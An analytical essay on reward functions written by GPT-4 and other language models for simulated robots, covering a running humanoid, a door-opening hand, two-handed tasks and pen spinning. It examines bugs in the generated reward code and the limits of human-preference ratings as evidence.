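### Four comments on a running humanoid

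Eureka's automatic search measured the simulated humanoid's fitness by its forward speed. Ma and colleagues also ran a version without this formula, in which a person reviewed the result and commented in everyday language, and GPT-4 then revised the reward. GPT-4 wrote one program per round instead of 16, so four comments led to five rewards.

| Reward | What GPT-4 wrote or changed | Comment on the result |
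|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewarded forward speed; penalised effort, joints at their limits and falling | Looks like a "forward squat jump" |
| 2 | Added bonuses for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground | Looks like a "duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso |
| 3 | Doubled the upright bonus, rewarded height and penalised a torso below 1 metre | Hops forward on one foot |
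| 4 | Penalised uneven use of the legs and fast rotation; dropped the terms for height | Asks for the penalty on a low torso again |
| 5 | Restored that penalty | – |

The first three comments are about movement. Few people defining running would think to rule out squat jumps, duck walks and one-legged hops, but each was easy to name once the robot did it. The fourth comment is about the code. The person noticed that GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso while trying to fix the hopping. Someone who saw only videos would probably not have noticed until the duck walk came back.

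Some of the new terms do not measure what their names suggest. The robot's state is a list of 108 numbers, and Ma and colleagues print the code that puts them in order. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses two entries that hold joint forces instead of the foot sensor readings, which come later in the list. It counts how many of the two entries are exactly zero, but simulated joint forces almost never are, so the penalty probably had no effect.

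The bonus for alternating legs is the difference between the first two joint angles in the list. In another version of the humanoid, whose joint order is available, the first two joints are both in the waist. If the order is the same here, the bonus has nothing to do with the legs. Even if both were leg joints, the robot could earn the bonus by keeping one leg forward all the time. The reward has no record of earlier time steps, so it cannot measure whether the legs alternate.

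The terms for torso height, upright posture and rotation do use the right entries, so they may account for much of the improvement. Chance may also account for some of it, since each comment led to a single new program and retraining on the old one might have produced a different gait too.

### Speed and the look of a gait

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with the comments and one of the humanoid trained on the best reward from the automatic search. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning and had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. The researchers describe its gait as safer and more stable.

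The automatic search tried up to 400 rewards, 100 times as many as the person commented on, but it selected them for speed alone. Searching more thoroughly for speed would not have helped, because the students evidently cared about something else. The result doesn't show that the comments were necessary, since GPT-4 might have produced a similar gait if the first prompt had specified an upright, stable run. Ma and colleagues did not report testing this. As in the vote on ICPL's jump, everyone also compared the same two videos, so the vote is weak evidence about the methods in general.

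A gait can sometimes be made both faster and better-looking. Suppose gait A reaches 7 metres per second and looks frantic, B reaches 6 and looks steady, and C reaches 5 and looks clumsy. A search for speed would pick A, while many viewers would pick B. Choosing between A and B means giving up either speed or looks, but moving from C to B improves both. Speed and looks conflict only once the search has found gaits that are hard to beat on either count.

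This may be why REvolve's human-guided search produced a faster and better-liked humanoid than its automatic version did. The best human-guided reward gave an average speed of 5.67, compared with 4.71 for the best automatic one. Ma and colleagues report 7.68 for Eureka's reward and 5.92 for the official one on a humanoid in the same simulator, MuJoCo. The training set-ups differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that REvolve's robots could still have improved in both speed and how well people liked them.

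### How people rated REvolve's runner

The humanoid in Hazra and colleagues' experiment has 17 motors and has to run for 1,000 steps without falling. As with driving, new evaluators compared videos of the best policy from each method. The table also includes their ratings for a robot hand that opens a door. The percentages are REvolve's expected score against each of the other methods, calculated from the differences in Elo rating.

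| Method | Running: Elo | REvolve's expected score | Door: Elo | REvolve's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1586 | – | 1594 | – |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1557 | 54% | 1522 | 60% |
| REvolve Auto | 1514 | 60% | 1524 | 60% |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1434 | 71% | 1443 | 70% |
| Expert-written reward | 1407 | 74% | 1415 | 74% |

For running, replacing automatic feedback with human feedback raised the rating by 72 points for REvolve and 123 for Eureka. Replacing Eureka's search with REvolve's raised it by 29 points with human feedback and 80 with automatic feedback. Human feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than the search method, whereas in driving the search method mattered at least as much. Hazra and colleagues suggest that this is because the automatic feedback on running is sparse, consisting mainly of a speed, while the driving formula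 combines speed, position and collisions. As with driving, though, the ratings are too uncertain to tell whether the 29-point gap between REvolve and Eureka is real.

REvolve Auto produced the slower runner even though it selected for speed. One possible explanation is that its fitness formula gives zero to any robot that falls before the end. Early in a search, when most robots fall, a person watching the videos can pick out a promising stride that the formula scores the same as a hopeless one.

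### A winning reward with no term for gait

GPT-4's instructions for the runner measured success by speed, but also included the sentence "Agent locomotion should be more human like." The best reward from the human-guided search is

$$R = \big(e^{0.1 v} - 1\big) - 0.05\,\mathrm{Var}(q) - h$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed and $q$ is the torso's orientation, written as four numbers. The height penalty $h$ is 0 when the torso's height $z$ is between 1 and 2 metres, and $e^{-|z - 1.5|}$ otherwise.

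At a speed of 5.67, the first term is worth 0.76. The orientation term never subtracts more than 0.0125, because the squares of its four numbers always add up to 1, which limits their variance to 0.25. A comment in the code says this term encourages stability, but it measures how much the four numbers differ from each other at one moment, not how much the torso wobbles over time.

The penalty also favours the wrong posture. An upright robot facing straight ahead has the orientation quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0), which incurs a penalty of about 0.009. The penalty is zero when all four components are equal, but a robot with that orientation has a horizontal spine. The penalty for staying upright is small enough that running 0.05 metres per second faster offsets it.

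The height penalty has a similar flaw. It shrinks from 0.61 at the edge of the permitted range to 0.27 when the torso is 20 centimetres above the ground. This hardly matters, because the run ends as soon as the torso leaves the range and the robot loses all later rewards.

In practice, the reward is for running fast without falling, which is also what REvolve Auto's fitness formula measures. The reward has no term for stride, symmetry, arm movement or effort, although the state includes joint positions and velocities. REvolve Auto's best reward gives posture more weight than this one does. Going by the variable labels in its code, an upright torso earns about 1.1 per step, compared with 7.5 for running at 4.71. A reader could not tell from the two programs which search used human judges.

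The evaluators may have influenced which policy won without changing what the reward measures. Each rating applies to one trained policy, and two training runs on the same reward can produce different gaits. If one run happened to produce a natural-looking gait, the evaluators would have voted for it and the search would have kept its reward, even though no term in the formula specified that gait. Faster running may also have looked better to the evaluators, in which case a reward for speed was enough to win their votes.

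To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train ten new policies on the printed reward and show them to new evaluators. If all ten had the preferred gait, the formula would be enough to produce it in that simulator. If the gaits varied widely, the human judgement would be in the chosen policy rather than the formula, and someone who reused the code on another robot would get speed but not necessarily the preferred gait. Hazra and colleagues retrained policies on their driving rewards in new environments, but not on their humanoid rewards, because the simulator has only one version of that task.

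The comments in Ma and colleagues' experiment are easier to trace in the reward code. "The torso is very low" became a penalty below 1 metre, which a reader can find and change. A vote between two videos gives GPT-4 no such phrase to turn into a term, so the reasons evaluators cannot name for preferring a gait are the least likely to reach the formula. The humanoid jump in Yu, Tan and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since the volunteer wanted a two-legged jump but the reward never required the legs to move together.

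### Sprinting and balancing

*STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a search much like Eureka's to train a simulated humanoid with 16 joints to sprint on flat, wavy and randomly uneven ground. GPT-4o mini wrote ten rewards per round for three rounds, and the researchers repeated the search ten times on each terrain. They scored each method by its highest task score across five training runs. STRIDE's score was three times Eureka's on wavy ground and more than 2.5 times Eureka's on uneven ground.

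Part of the gap may come from faulty code, which leaves few working reward programs to choose from, however good the selection method is. Wu and colleagues report success rates over the three rounds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0 for Eureka, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for STRIDE. These appear to be the shares of generated programs that ran. At a rate of 0.1, a round of ten programs has a 35 per cent chance of containing none that work. Eureka's original experiments used GPT-4 and 16 programs per round, which made this much less likely.

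Wu and colleagues also describe STRIDE's gait as more natural and fluid than Eureka's, and support this with images of the robots after 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The images can show posture and limb position, but they are poor evidence of fluidity, which depends on how the robots move between the images. Ratings of whole videos by people who did not know which method had produced each video would be more convincing.

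Policies trained on some of these rewards have also run on real robots. Ma and colleagues mention a preliminary experiment in which a real robot hopped after training on a Eureka reward. Hazra and colleagues cite a 2024 follow-up, *DrEureka*, in which a physical four-legged robot performed a balancing task after training in simulation on rewards written by a language model. These results matter for REvolve because they show that a policy trained on generated reward code can work on real hardware. But success at balancing can be measured by whether the robot stays up, so it doesn't depend on capturing anyone's sense of a good gait. Sadikoglu and colleagues' trotting robot came closer to a test of style on hardware, but they measured the timing of its steps.

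### Two hands and a simple test of success

The 20 two-handed tasks include opening scissors, stacking blocks, taking the cap off a pen and throwing an object from one hand to the other. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on 15 of them. Each task has a short formula for success. For example, a thrown object has to come within 3 centimetres of its target, and a cup within 45 degrees of the desired angle. None of the formulas measures how hard the hands grip or whether they bang things together.

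A formula can even miss part of the stated task. In the kettle task, the hands are supposed to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the attempt counts as a success as soon as the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, even if the kettle hasn't tilted. A person watching the video would notice at once if the hands never poured.

The same task shows why an expert's reward can fail even when it contains sensible terms. The expert rewarded the hands for keeping their fingers near the two handles. Once both hands were close enough, they could also earn a reward for moving the spout towards the bucket. The policy succeeded 11 per cent of the time. After one round of revision by GPT-4, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, with the same three terms but different weights:

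| Movement | Expert's reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spout 1 metre closer to the bucket | 2 | 10 |
| Right fingers 1 metre closer to the kettle handle, in total | 1 | up to 0.3 |
| Left fingers 1 metre closer to the bucket handle, in total | 1 | up to 0.2 |

Under the expert's reward, bringing the spout closer by a given distance was worth twice as much as bringing the right-hand fingers closer by the same total distance. Under the revised reward, it was worth at least 33 times as much. Knowing how to pour from a kettle doesn't help much in choosing between these ratios, because the right one depends on how the hands learn.

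Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards resembled the experts' on nine other tasks by correlating the two rewards across every step of training. Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward trained the better policy. For a robot hand turning an object, the correlation was −0.26, but Eureka's normalised score was 1.45, where the expert reward's score is 1.

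That reward looks faulty when read as a description of the goal. As printed, its rotation term can give an object half a turn from the target orientation the same score as one that matches it. The policy trained on it still beat the one trained on the expert's reward. Reward code may therefore train good behaviour while poorly describing what makes it good, which weakens the case for treating the code as a record of human judgement.

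### Spinning a pen

The most striking result in Ma and colleagues' study is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. They describe it as the first to do so at speed. They did not change the simulator's physics, and they trained the hand in two stages:

1. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to a target orientation. The hand practised with random targets, and a new target appeared each time it reached one.
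2. The researchers replaced the random targets with a fixed sequence of orientations that make up one spin. When the hand reached the last, the sequence began again, so it could keep spinning until time ran out.

The reward was the same in both training stages. A hand trained on both stages completed many spins in a row, but a hand trained only on the first stage, or only on the spinning sequence, could not complete a single spin. With the reward fixed, the order of practice therefore determined whether the hand succeeded. Someone who had started with the full task might have concluded that the reward was bad.

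Pen spinning is a clear case of tacit skill. People who can do it would struggle to explain what each finger does, much as Polanyi's cyclist cannot explain how he keeps his balance. The researchers still had an explicit test for the skill. They specified only the orientations of the pen, and training produced the finger movements. Judging whether one spin looks more elegant than another would be a different task, because counting completed spins doesn't measure elegance.

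### Opening a door

Hazra and colleagues treat door opening as a tacit task, although it is easy to check whether a simulated hand turns the handle and opens the door within 400 steps. The fitness formula for REvolve Auto, the automatic version, gives 1 if the hand takes 50 steps or fewer, falls linearly to 0.5 at 400 steps, and gives 0 for failure. The best reward from the human-guided search scored 0.81, and the best from REvolve Auto scored 0.64. If the hand succeeded every time, these scores would correspond to about 183 and 302 steps.

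The human-guided reward is

$$R = -e^{-d/10} + e^{(\alpha - 1.35)/5} + B$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the palm to the handle and $\alpha$ is the angle of the door in radians. The bonus $B$ is 100 once the door reaches 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees), and 0 before that. The second term is 1 from that point on.

The distance term has the wrong sign. It is −1 when the palm is on the handle and about −0.90 when the palm is a metre away, so the hand loses reward as it approaches the door it has to open. GPT-4 labelled this term a cost, which should grow with distance, but $e^{-d/10}$ shrinks. The penalties in Eureka's object-turning reward and in the running rewards from ICPL contain the same mistake. The prompts for both Eureka and REvolve recommend exponentials to keep rewards within a fixed range, which may encourage the mistake.

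The large bonus explains why the error did so little damage. Suppose the discount rate is 0.99, as in training, the hand keeps its palm on the handle from the start, and the door stays shut until step 183. The penalty for each step before that is about 0.24, and the bonus is worth about 16 after discounting, so the return is about −4. If the palm instead stays a metre away for all 400 steps, the penalty is only 0.14 per step, but the return is about −14, so opening the door is clearly better.

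The bonus can't help until the hand has opened the door. Before then, the distance term penalises moving the palm towards the handle, and the door term adds at most 0.24 for moving the door all the way. The hand probably reached the handle through random exploration, which the learning algorithm encourages. Moving 10 centimetres closer reduces the reward by only about 0.01 per step, so the penalty was small enough to overcome.

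The expert's reward for this task seems to contain the same error. Hazra and colleagues say one of its terms rewards bringing the palm closer to the handle, but as printed the term adds 0.1 times the distance between them. The reward also gives large bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 points as the door passes three angles, so the wrong sign on a small term could easily go unnoticed. Neither evaluators nor a fitness formula can detect such an error if the trained hand still opens the door.

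REvolve Auto's best reward instead discourages the hand from finishing the task. It gives the hand about 0.05 per step once the door passes 1 radian (57 degrees) and about −0.05 per step before that. It also includes a small term for the position of the palm relative to the handle, but no bonus for finishing. Completing the task at 1.35 radians ends the episode and stops the rewards, so the hand would collect more by holding the door just short of that angle until time runs out. If the trained hand partly learned to delay, that would help explain why it took about 302 steps.

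How much of this task is tacit depends on what the evaluators were judging. GPT-4's instructions asked for a hand that opens the door "as fast as possible", which a step counter can measure exactly. REvolve scored highest on the formula, followed by REvolve Auto and the human-guided version of Eureka, which were about level. Human ratings gave the same order, with only two points between second and third. Evaluators could have produced these results just by choosing the faster hand.

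The running task gives slightly more evidence that people were judging something other than what the formula measures. REvolve Auto and the human-guided version of Eureka again scored about the same on the formula, but people rated Eureka's runner 43 points higher, which corresponds to winning 56 per cent of comparisons. That lead is too small to rule out chance.

Nothing in the winning hand reward suggests that the evaluators cared how the hand opened the door. The program receives joint velocities and forces as inputs, but its formula uses neither. A violent pull and a gentle one earn the same reward if they follow the same path in the same number of steps. To find out whether people judge care as well as speed, researchers could show them pairs of videos in which both hands open the door in the same number of steps. If people still agreed on which was better, they would be judging something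 visible that the step counter doesn't measure.
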